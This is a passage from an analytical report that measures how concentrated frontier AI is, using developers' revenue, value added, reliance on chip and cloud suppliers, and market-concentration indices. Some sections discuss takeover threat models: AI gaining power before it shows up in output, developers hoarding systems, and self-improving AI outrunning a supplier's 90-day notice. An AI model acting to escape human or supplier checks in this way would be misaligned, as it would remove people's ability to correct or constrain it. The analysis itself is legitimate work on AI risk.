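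The accounting method barely changes Anthropic's or OpenAI's share of the world economy, but it greatly affects how the two rank against each other. At the end of September, Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion. That was 42% more than OpenAI's revenue when counted by OpenAI's own method, but almost exactly equal to it when counted by Anthropic's. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are hard to add to the table because their models mostly improve search, advertising and other products whose revenue the parent companies would have had without them.

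### Why revenue is not output

Economists measure a firm's output by its value added, which is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. What remains covers wages, profit and the wear on the firm's own equipment. The subtraction prevents double counting. If a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $58 of that to cloud companies, adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would count the $58 twice.

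Anthropic produced roughly 0.01% to 0.03% of world output in the third quarter, based on its accounts. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion and staff $1.7 billion. Subtracting only compute and infrastructure from revenue leaves value added of $7.1 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts total operating expenses at $17.5 billion, including $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations, which leaves about $3.9 billion of other costs. If all of that also went to suppliers, value added was only $3.1 billion. At an annual rate, value added was therefore between $12.6 billion and $28 billion.

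The same calculation almost certainly gives a negative output for OpenAI, even though it is one of the two most capable AI developers in the world. Its operating loss in the quarter was $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), so its value added was positive only if it paid its staff more than that. Anthropic's whole payroll was less than a sixth of that amount.

Part of the explanation is that training a model is an investment, more like building a factory than buying electricity. National accountants count the software and research a firm makes for its own use as output, usually valued at cost. If half of Anthropic's compute bill went to research and training, this rule would add about $5 billion to its value added for the quarter. It would add perhaps $6 billion to OpenAI's value added, which might still be negative.

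Value added also depends on who owns the chips and how much they cost to rent. If Anthropic had owned its data centres instead of renting them, most of the $9.9 billion would have counted as its own output, though its AI would have done the same work. The half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) imply that compute cost Anthropic about 72% of its revenue in the first quarter. It cost 48% in the second quarter and 58% in the third, partly because the company bought $5 billion of it on expensive short-term terms. Swings this large could make a developer's share of output fall while its revenue and its use of AI were rising.

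Neither revenue nor value added includes what users gain beyond the price they pay. Only a little over 100 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users pay anything. Paying customers also gain when prices fall. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts.

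### Baumann's fraction

Tobias Baumann calls a takeoff soft if the fraction of world economic activity due to autonomous AI rises slowly. Baumann prefers this measure to dating the arrival of "human-level" AI because AI will probably surpass people in some fields well before others, so there may be no single date. Baumann suggests timing the rise in economic time, which adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, and political time, which adjusts for how fast society is changing, as well as calendar time.

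To measure locality, we have to multiply this fraction by one developer's part of it:

activity due to one developer's AI = fraction due to all AI × that developer's part of it

If AI carried out 10% of the world's economic activity and one developer's systems did 40% of that, the developer's share would be 4%, though its revenue could be far less than 4% of world output.

The first factor is hard to measure. If a lawyer and an AI system draft a contract that neither could have drafted alone, the whole contract could be credited to either one. Baumann's word "autonomous" avoids this problem by limiting the count to what AI does by itself, but it leaves out much of what people now use AI for.

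Falling prices cause a deeper problem. Imagine that lawyers charge $500 for a standard contract until AI can write one for $1 of compute, and competition pushes the price down to about $1. AI now writes every such contract, but its recorded contribution to the economy is about $1 per contract, instead of $500 at the old price. Cheap, competitive AI could therefore take over whole occupations while adding little to the recorded revenue of the firms that make it. One suggested remedy is to find industries where AI has lowered prices and treat the savings as a minimum estimate of what AI contributes. This requires knowing what prices would have been without AI, and it misses services that nobody sold before.

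This objection weakens revenue more as a measure of AI's total effect than as a measure of locality. In the example, clients get the $499 saving because developers compete. A developer with a monopoly could charge $400 for the same contract and keep most of the gain. The AI does the same work in both cases, but revenue is large only in the monopoly case, which is also the only local one. The price cuts of 2026 are thus modest evidence that competition is spreading some of the gains from AI to its users.

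### Can power shift before output does?

Revenue can reveal a monopolist only if the monopolist sells something. Daniel Kokotajlo's argument against using economic output to time a takeoff concerns AI that gains power in ways other than sales. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but different advances may cause each, and with different delays, so anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why.

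Kokotajlo gives several reasons why power might shift before economic output does. The skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. AI must also be cheaper than workers to replace them, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for a single system that helped it win power. That is $365 million a year, or less than 0.001% of world output. Growth also requires developing new products, building factories and outcompeting established firms, which can take longer than a conquest. Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. Finally, states or companies may hoard their best AI instead of selling it.

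All of these apply to locality. Hoarding, the strategy of Hanson's imaginary UberTool, applies most directly. A fall in revenue per dollar of compute does not reliably show that a developer has begun to hoard. Anthropic's fell from just over $2 to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, but the main reason appears to be the expensive short-term compute.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. One critic replied that growth accelerated much earlier in the conquering countries. Britain's population, a rough stand-in for output before industrialisation, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. The figures for the world were about 0.09% and 0.18%. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the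 leading countries is a better guide than the world total, and that the example supported the argument less than it had seemed to. This matters for measuring locality because a share of output compares the leader with the world, so it would have captured some of the early acceleration that the world total missed.

Defenders of output as a measure also argue more generally that a project on its way to dominance should pass through a stage when it could earn enormous sums. This follows if, as Paul Christiano expects, somewhat weaker AI arrives before AI that could overpower everyone and is already useful enough to speed up growth. Christiano defines a slow takeoff by how world output doubles. Output also has the advantage of weighing every use of AI by what people will pay for it, so it reflects whether they find a model worth using, which a benchmark of its ability to do a job can't show.

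This reply is convincing for a developer that sells what it makes and improves gradually. It is much weaker if a developer with enough money decides not to sell, or if the useful stage lasts only a few months, because customers need time to reorganise their work around a new system.

Share prices could in principle give an earlier warning, because investors pay for profits they expect in the future. Kokotajlo agrees that they are a better guide than world output, though not a great one. The price range in Anthropic's November filing valued it at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Suppose investors saw a 1% chance that in ten years one of these firms would make annual profits equal to half of today's world output. If they valued the firm then at twenty times its annual profit and discounted the future at 10% a year, that chance alone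 would be worth about $3.9 trillion, more than three times either firm's valuation. Evidently, investors either see a smaller chance of this or doubt that such a powerful company would still pay its shareholders.

### How much a small share can tell us

The leading developers' tiny shares of world output show that most of the world's income still goes elsewhere and that no AI company is yet rich enough to buy control of the economy. But they are weak evidence about whether a future takeoff will be local. All AI investment comes to less than 1% of world output, so even a company about to pull far ahead of every rival would have a small share today.

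A developer would not need a large share of world output to dominate AI. At the 2026 level of investment, anyone able to spend about $1 trillion a year, or 1% of world output, could pay for all the AI chips and data centres under construction. Anthropic's revenue run rate in October was about a twelfth of that. If its revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would reach $1 trillion a year in about twenty months. That is unlikely, because growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and the company warns in its filing that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly.

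## How much does a leading developer depend on others?

In late 2026, every leading AI developer relied on other firms for things it could not have replaced within a year, above all new chips. Compute and infrastructure, most of it rented, made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter, while staff made up only about a tenth. Measures of shares and leads don't capture this dependence. Two developers can have equal shares of the world's compute and equally good models, yet one may own its chips while the other rents them from a competitor that could take them back. Suppliers can also capture some of the gains from a takeoff by raising their prices as a developer grows richer.

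### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

The engineer Eric Drexler objects to dividing AI systems into those that improve themselves and those that don't. Technology already helps people make better technology, so in a sense the whole world improves itself. Self-improvement then falls on a spectrum from global, where the entire world works to improve a system, to local, where one system improves only itself and outside help adds very little.

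Hanson (1999) argued in *Dreams of Autarky* that people who think about future technology expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. A small tribe once made almost everything it used, but a modern factory buys parts from all over the world because specialists who work near each other get much better at what they do, and this gain far outweighs the cost of transport. Hanson used nanotechnology to show how outside inputs limit a breakthrough. Manufacturing made up about 15% of American output at the time, but the machines and buildings for it made up only about 5%. Making that equipment almost free would leave the other two thirds of manufacturing costs unchanged unless something else automated the rest of the work.

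The essay also covers the "local singularity", its name for an extremely local takeoff. Hanson thought this would need a field of technology so powerful and autonomous that one small group could keep advancing it without help from other fields, and could overpower the world with those advances alone. He wrote that "the world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description". Chip design is closer to the opposite, since each generation is harder than the last and progress continues only because a richer world can spend more on it.

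Hanson reposted the essay in November 2008, during the debate with Yudkowsky. In *seq rerun dreams of autarky*, a later discussion of it, a reader replied that an AI could speed up the work around it more easily by copying itself than by bringing people up to speed. This answer works well for inputs that consist of thinking, such as programming, but poorly for chips and electricity, which copies of a program cannot supply without factories and power stations.

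### What a developer has to buy

The table lists a frontier developer's main inputs. The times are rough estimates and assume the developer has money and other suppliers are willing to sell.

| Input | Main suppliers | When a cut-off would start to hurt | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | About ten large cloud companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX | At once, or after a notice period | Months if others have room, one to two years for a new site |
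| Chip designs | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | After months, as orders run out | Two to three years for a new design |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | After months | Three to five years |
| Lithography machines | ASML alone | After a year or more | Probably over a decade |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | After months | Two to four years |
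| Electricity | Many power companies, but often one per site | At once | One to five years for new plants |
| Capital | Many investors, including the chip and cloud suppliers | After months or years | Months |
| Data | Websites, users and many data-labelling firms | Slowly | Weeks to months |
| Research staff | A few thousand people per developer | At once | Years |

A leading developer has the fewest alternatives in the chip supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Its first Arizona factory took more than three years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to full production at the end of 2024, even though TSMC already knew how to make the chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. It delivered the first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers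 began using the machines for mass production about thirteen years later.

Losing TSMC or ASML would greatly damage AI progress but might hardly change how concentrated a takeoff is in one developer. Developers could keep running the chips they already have, and all the American developers would lose new supplies together, so their shares of computing power would stay roughly the same. By contrast, a cloud company that turns away one customer slows only that customer. The whole industry's dependence on a few suppliers therefore matters less for concentration than one developer's dependence on a supplier that its rivals don't need.

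Electricity has many suppliers, but a data centre can't easily move to another grid. Some builders avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. The Better Data Center Project (2026), in *How AI is powered*, counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, about thirty times the capacity that forecasters expected OpenAI or Anthropic to have at the end of 2026. Developers may never build many of these plants. Developers that do build them will depend less on power companies and more on the three firms that make most large gas turbines.

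Anthropic depends on others less for money than for computers, at least in the short term. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. This would cover operating expenses at the third-quarter rate for 22 months even if it earned nothing. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its commitments to cloud companies at $475 billion or more, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. As of June 2026, customers had firmly committed to only about $10.8 billion in future payments, and many can reduce their use with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore needs customers to keep buying, or investors to keep lending, for years.

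Developers can replace data suppliers fairly quickly. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, in June 2025, OpenAI took its work elsewhere. Staff are much harder to replace if they act together. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days.

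### Renting from competitors

Anthropic has spread its computing across many suppliers, but several of them compete with it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes the three largest cloud companies at least $276 billion (Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion), whether or not it uses their computers. Google also develops Gemini, which competes directly with Claude. These contracts limit Anthropic's freedom more clearly than they protect its supply. If a supplier broke one, Anthropic might win compensation in court, but it would have to run its models without that supplier's computers in the meantime.

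SpaceX owns another competitor, SpaceXAI, and its agreement with Anthropic is easier to end. Anthropic is renting the Memphis computers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that price, the rent would have been 38% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power, because Anthropic seems to have paid well above the usual rate.

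The agreement has since grown. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft filing put the agreement's maximum value at $84.5 billion, with the same 90-day notice period. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found in the October filing that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once delivery was complete, and that the terms ruled out notice before January 2027. If that rule binds both companies, SpaceX could take its computers back from about April 2027.

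SpaceX may have little wish to stop renting to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking its first Memphis data centre to its others because of connection delays and a mix of chips. It was renting out capacity it found hard to use for its own models. According to Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*, Elon Musk said in November that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic got anything like that, it would depend much more on a rival's decision to renew.

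A supplier's power also depends on how much it needs the customer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of each of Anthropic's contracts to the supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
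| Amazon | 1.5% |

SpaceX would lose the most by leaving, so its right to leave on 90 days' notice is less of a threat. Google would lose about 4% of its revenue if it dropped Anthropic. Amazon would lose even less revenue, but cutting off Anthropic's computers would destroy much of the value of its holdings in Anthropic. Amazon valued those holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. These investments give Amazon and Google little formal control. Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google 14.99%, and the shares they hold through these investments carry no votes.

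OpenAI depends on fewer computing suppliers than Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts the face value of OpenAI's computing contracts at $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Three quarters of OpenAI's future computing would come from these two companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for about 41% of Anthropic's $672 billion in contracts. Some of these sums are upper limits, and contracts for future years show little about who runs a developer's models today.

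### Own data centres, own chips

Anthropic intends to become less dependent on cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes an early step, a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic is also adding AMD as a chip supplier alongside Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

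A developer with many suppliers may still depend heavily on one that provides several inputs. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can also borrow up to $42 billion from it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic never receives this money in cash and can use it only to pay rent on Broadcom's chips. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Broadcom issues the notes during a breach of the terms. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales fell, it could lose income and credit together.

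Several developers design chips or plan to. Google has run much of its AI on its own TPUs for years, and Meta had its own chips made in small numbers in 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. A developer that designs its own chip no longer has to pay Nvidia's profit margin or wait for Nvidia to fill its orders. But no AI developer manufactures its own advanced chips. Each still needs TSMC to make them, ASML's machines to print them and one of three companies to supply the memory.

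### What would self-sufficiency cost?

The simplest measure of independence is the share of inputs that a developer supplies itself. Anthropic supplied about 10% of its inputs by cost in the third quarter of 2026, if we count only its staff as its own. Economists who study firms often divide value added by revenue instead, which gives 18% to 42%. This ratio includes profit, so it can rise just because a developer raises its prices.

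Trade economists have a formula for turning such a share into a loss. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many standard models of trade give the same answer for how much real income a country would lose by ending all trade:

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between home and foreign products when their relative price changes. In 2000, λ was about 0.93 for the United States. With ε = 5, the country would have lost only 1.4% of its income by closing its borders to trade. A country with λ = 0.2 would lose about 28%.

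| Share of inputs supplied at home (λ) | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 2 | Loss if ε = 1 | Loss if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 14% |
| 20% | 28% | 55% | 80% | 96% |
| 10% | 37% | 68% | 90% | 99% |

For Anthropic, λ = 0.1 and ε = 5 give a loss of 37%. This is far too low, because Anthropic could not run its models at all without other companies' computers. The formula goes wrong because economists estimate ε from ordinary trade, in which prices change a little and buyers switch between similar goods, such as French and Italian wine. A chipmaker that can't get ASML's machines has no comparable product to buy.

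Cost shares are especially misleading for cheap but essential inputs. Suppose an input makes up 1% of a developer's costs and nothing works without it. The formula with λ = 0.99 and ε = 5 gives a loss of 0.2%, but the true loss is 100%. The formula gives the right answer only if ε is close to zero, where the loss approaches 100% however small the outside share is. The formula also compares economies that have had years to adjust. Substitutes are scarcer in the first months after a cut-off, which may be the only months that matter in a fast takeoff.

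The formula is therefore a reasonable guide for a large country with many industries, and Davidson replies to Hanson's kind of argument that a bloc with most of the world's economy could bear the cost of cutting off trade. For a single firm, counting the suppliers that could halt its work is more useful. Halting could, for example, mean depriving the firm of half its compute for at least six months. By that definition, probably no single cloud company could halt Anthropic in late 2026, though Microsoft or Oracle might come close to halting OpenAI. TSMC and ASML could halt the growth of any American developer.

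### How long could a developer continue alone?

A third measure is how many months of progress a developer could make after a cut-off. This depends first on who owns its chips. If Google lost access to all new chips, it would still have the ones it owned, which came to roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, most of them already running. Anthropic would also keep working without new chips, but if its cloud suppliers withdrew as well, it would have very little computing power left.

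For a developer that keeps its chips, progress would slow but not stop. Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. We can estimate the slowdown from effective compute. Suppose a developer's physical compute normally quadruples each year and its software becomes three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If its stock of chips stopped growing and its software kept improving at the same rate, a year alone would bring:

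12 × ln 3 / ln 12 = 5.3 months of normal progress

This is probably too high for a developer like today's. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and part of their current pace comes from getting more chips for experiments every year. A developer cut off from the world would also miss ideas that its rivals publish.

Rapid progress in software could make up for all of this. In the example, the developer would lose nothing if its software became twelve times as efficient each year instead of three, which is a little over twice the normal rate in logarithmic terms. Copies of its own AI could do the additional research, using only chips it already has and the electricity to run them. This would come close to the autonomous technology that Hanson had never seen. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of Anthropic's business plan,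 and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

The additional AI researchers would still have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments, and software progress does nothing for a developer whose suppliers take the chips away. But suppliers need time to act, and how much a developer can gain during a 90-day notice period depends on how fast its software improves. Software that becomes three times as efficient in a year improves only about 1.3-fold in 90 days. If its efficiency doubled every month, it would improve eightfold, and a supplier that waited for clear evidence before giving notice might be too late.

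## What do standard market-concentration indices say about frontier AI?

By the standard indices of competition law, frontier AI is highly concentrated or hardly concentrated, depending on which firms are counted in the market. A market of only the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates would exceed American regulators' threshold for high concentration. Adding everyone else who runs AI chips would probably cut the index by more than half, to well below that threshold.

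### How the indices work

The simplest index is the combined share of the top n firms. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the top two have 70%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares, which for the same market is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. For this market it is 3.3.

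The top firms' combined share doesn't show how they divide it. Suppose the top four have 80% of a market and twenty small firms have 1% each. If the top four have 20% each, the HHI is 1,620, equivalent to 6.2 equal firms. If one of them has 77%, more than all other firms combined, and the other three have 1% each, the HHI is about 5,950, equivalent to 1.7 equal firms.

The HHI sets a range for the largest firm's market share but doesn't determine it. As a percentage, that share is at least the HHI divided by 100 and at most the HHI's square root. In a market with an HHI of 1,800, the largest firm could therefore have anywhere from 18% to 42%. No firm can have more than half of a market unless the HHI is above 2,500, and one firm must have more than half if the HHI is above 5,000.

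The HHI can also rise when the leader's advantage over its rivals shrinks, so it can mislead as a measure of locality. If a leader has 40% of the market and sixty rivals have 1% each, the HHI is 1,660. If one rival also has 40% and twenty others have 1% each, it is 3,220. Competition authorities have good reason to prefer the first market, because two large firms can coordinate prices more easily than sixty-one firms. But someone worried about a local takeoff might prefer the second, because the leader has an equal.

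### Where competition law draws the line

American regulators use the HHI mainly to judge mergers. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. A merger of firms with market shares of a% and b% raises the HHI by 2ab points, so a merger of firms with 20% and 5% adds 200 points.

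The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982. The agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. In *Merger Guidelines* (2025), FTC chairman Ferguson told staff to keep using the 2023 text, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still describes it as the agencies' framework. The 30% threshold, which comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling, has a less certain future. According to the Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), defenders value the rule because businesses can predict its effects, while critics object that it relies on outdated economics and puts a heavy burden on companies based on thin evidence.

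A firm that grows without merging doesn't break the law just by being large, but it may face stricter rules once a court or regulator finds that it dominates its market. In the American case against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly not enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's report *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in 2009, cites later rulings in which two appeals courts put the usual minimum at about 70% and a third put it well above 55%. The department knew of no court that had found monopoly power in a firm with less than half its market.

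European law sets a lower threshold for dominance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough to show dominance. Dominance is generally unlikely below 40%, but the Commission can still find it if, for example, rivals lack the capacity to take on more customers. This exception could matter in AI, where even Google could not meet all its customers' demand in July 2026. A firm that makes a loss, as OpenAI does, can also be dominant.

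The Commission is also revising its merger rules. According to Mondaq, under the April 2026 draft a merger would normally raise no concern if the firms' combined market share were below 25% or the post-merger HHI were below 1,000.

### Five developers or the whole world?

Among the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, OpenAI had 28.4% of the compute, Google DeepMind 25.8%, Anthropic 19.4%, Meta's lab 16.3% and SpaceXAI 10.0%. The HHI is therefore:

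809 + 668 + 377 + 264 + 101 ≈ 2,220

This HHI is equivalent to that of 4.5 equal firms and is well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, five firms can't have an HHI below 2,000, so any five developers Epoch chose to study would have counted as highly concentrated. Six equal firms would have an HHI of 1,667, which is below the threshold.

The table repeats the calculation with the three estimates of the world's AI compute from earlier in this report. The last column gives the highest possible HHI if no other user has more compute than OpenAI.

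| Market, million H100e | OpenAI's share | The five developers' part of the HHI | Highest HHI if OpenAI is the largest user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.13 (the five developers only) | 28% | 2,220 | 2,220 |
| 12 | 15% | 580 | 1,240 |
| 16 | 11% | 325 | 970 |
| 20 | 9% | 210 | 810 |

The five developers' part of the HHI shrinks so quickly because the index squares every share. They use 38% of 16 million H100e, so that part is 0.38², or about 15%, of what it was when the market included only them.

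The choice of market could change the outcome of a real merger case. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged at the end of 2025, the merger would have raised the HHI of the five-developer market by about 1,100 points and given the merged company a 48% share, failing both American tests. Measured against 16 million H100e, the same merger would have added about 160 points and given the company an 18% share. It would then have been below both American thresholds and within the Commission's draft safe harbour.

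Errors in the compute estimates matter far less. DeepMind's figure is the least certain in absolute terms, but the five-developer HHI stays between about 2,200 and 2,450 across that figure's 90% interval.

Courts define a market by asking what buyers would accept as a substitute, and the answer has decided antitrust cases. In the 1950s, du Pont made over 70% of American cellophane, but cellophane accounted for less than 20% of flexible packaging. The Supreme Court chose the broader market, and du Pont won. More recently, the FTC argued that Meta had a monopoly in social networking. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that the judge added TikTok and YouTube to the market, which put Meta's share of users' time below 50%. Adding TikTok alone would have been enough for Meta to win.

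Many economists think the Supreme Court got the cellophane case wrong. A monopolist raises its price until some customers start to leave, so at that price even poor substitutes look like competitors. Similarly, if an AI developer charged so much for a far better model that most customers settled for a free one, an observer might wrongly conclude that the two models compete closely.

For compute, the broad market seems better, because chips now used to recommend videos could be switched to running a language model. The broad market also fits the definition of locality, which compares one actor with the rest of the world. The narrow market is better for asking who might build the most capable model, since most users of AI chips outside it aren't trying to build one.

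### Published estimates

The latest published estimates of the HHI for AI models range from about 360 to 2,086, mainly because they count different things. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language-model prices, gives the highest figure, based on market shares in early 2026. Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured use on OpenRouter, a service for programmers, and also counted how many frontier models each developer had released. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships between companies.

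| Market | What the shares measure | HHI | Equal firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, early 2023 | Market share | 4,558 | 2.2 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Language models, early 2026 | Market share | 2,086 | 4.8 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Language models, July 2026 | Use on OpenRouter | 1,149 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models, 2025 | Models released | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
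| AI models, 2026 | Business relationships | 360 | 28 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| AI compute and hardware, 2026 | Business relationships | 540 | 19 | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | Revenue | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| Chip-design software, 2025 | Market share | 2,030 | 4.9 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | Market share | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging, 2025 | Market share | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
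| Machines that print the finest circuits | Market share | 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |

The lower figures for models are poor guides to who leads. A count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as the best one. OpenRouter's traffic comes mostly from programmers, and the largest supplier had only 19% of it. A count of relationships gives a small contract the same weight as one worth billions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that shares of revenue would probably give a higher HHI.

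The estimate of 2,086 is more relevant because it uses market shares, although it too covers only part of what developers do. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, and the top four firms' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. DeepSeek's share rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* classifies the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, which would have been correct under the 2010 thresholds, but 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the current ones.

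Narrower markets can be more concentrated than the whole market. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, divides OpenRouter's 2025 traffic by purpose and finds that a few commercial suppliers dominate translation, programming, legal work, and health-related work.

The estimate for cloud computing is better supported, because ownership of AI chips gives a similar result. Google had about 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together had another 46%. Depending on how those four divided their 46%, the HHI for chip owners was between about 1,150 and 1,700, a range that includes Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud revenue. The HHI is moderate even though five companies had 71% of the compute, because none had much more than a quarter.

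Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply towards the start of the supply chain. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which would make the HHI at least 7,400. That share presumably excludes chips that companies design for their own use, since Google's TPUs alone made up almost a fifth of all AI compute. But a firm with a monopoly in one input isn't necessarily likely to win a takeoff. ASML's market has the maximum HHI of 10,000, yet ASML doesn't train frontier models. Its monopoly lets it stop others, but doesn't by itself let it pull ahead of them.

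### What the indices miss in a takeoff

The HHI counts every developer as fully independent, but cloud companies own large stakes in some of the developers they supply. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. Economists sometimes adjust the HHI for a stake that carries no votes by adding the size of the stake times the two firms' shares. Google's stake in Anthropic can reach about 15%, so the largest possible addition to the five-developer HHI is:

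0.15 × 25.8 × 19.4 ≈ 75 points

A full merger would add about 1,000. The adjustment is small because Google would earn only a little from Anthropic's success, and so would have only slightly less reason to compete hard against it. It doesn't include Google's power as one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute. Counting the two companies as one actor would overstate concentration, because Google can't direct Anthropic's research. The true figure for this pair is between these two estimates, and no formula based on shareholdings can determine it.

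Calculating a separate index for each market also hides the fact that some firms operate in several. Google designs AI chips, rents out computers and trains frontier models, but each index includes only its share of that one market. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) treat this vertical integration as one of two main threats to competition in AI. The other is tipping, in which a firm's early advantage grows until it has nearly the whole market. They describe fierce competition among the leading developers today, but warn that the benefits of size may push the market towards concentration later, which a low HHI today does not rule out.

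A high HHI is less worrying when market shares change quickly. ChatGPT's share of American prompts in Comscore's sample, for example, fell from 70% to 50% in five months. An American court might infer monopoly power from a 70% share. Over the same period, the HHI of the seven assistants in the sample fell from more than 5,200 to at most 3,800. The European Commission accepts that high shares can be short-lived in fast-growing markets with rapid innovation, and gives them less weight there unless they remain stable. The HHI also doesn't depend on which firm holds which share, so it would stay the same if the top two firms swapped places every month.

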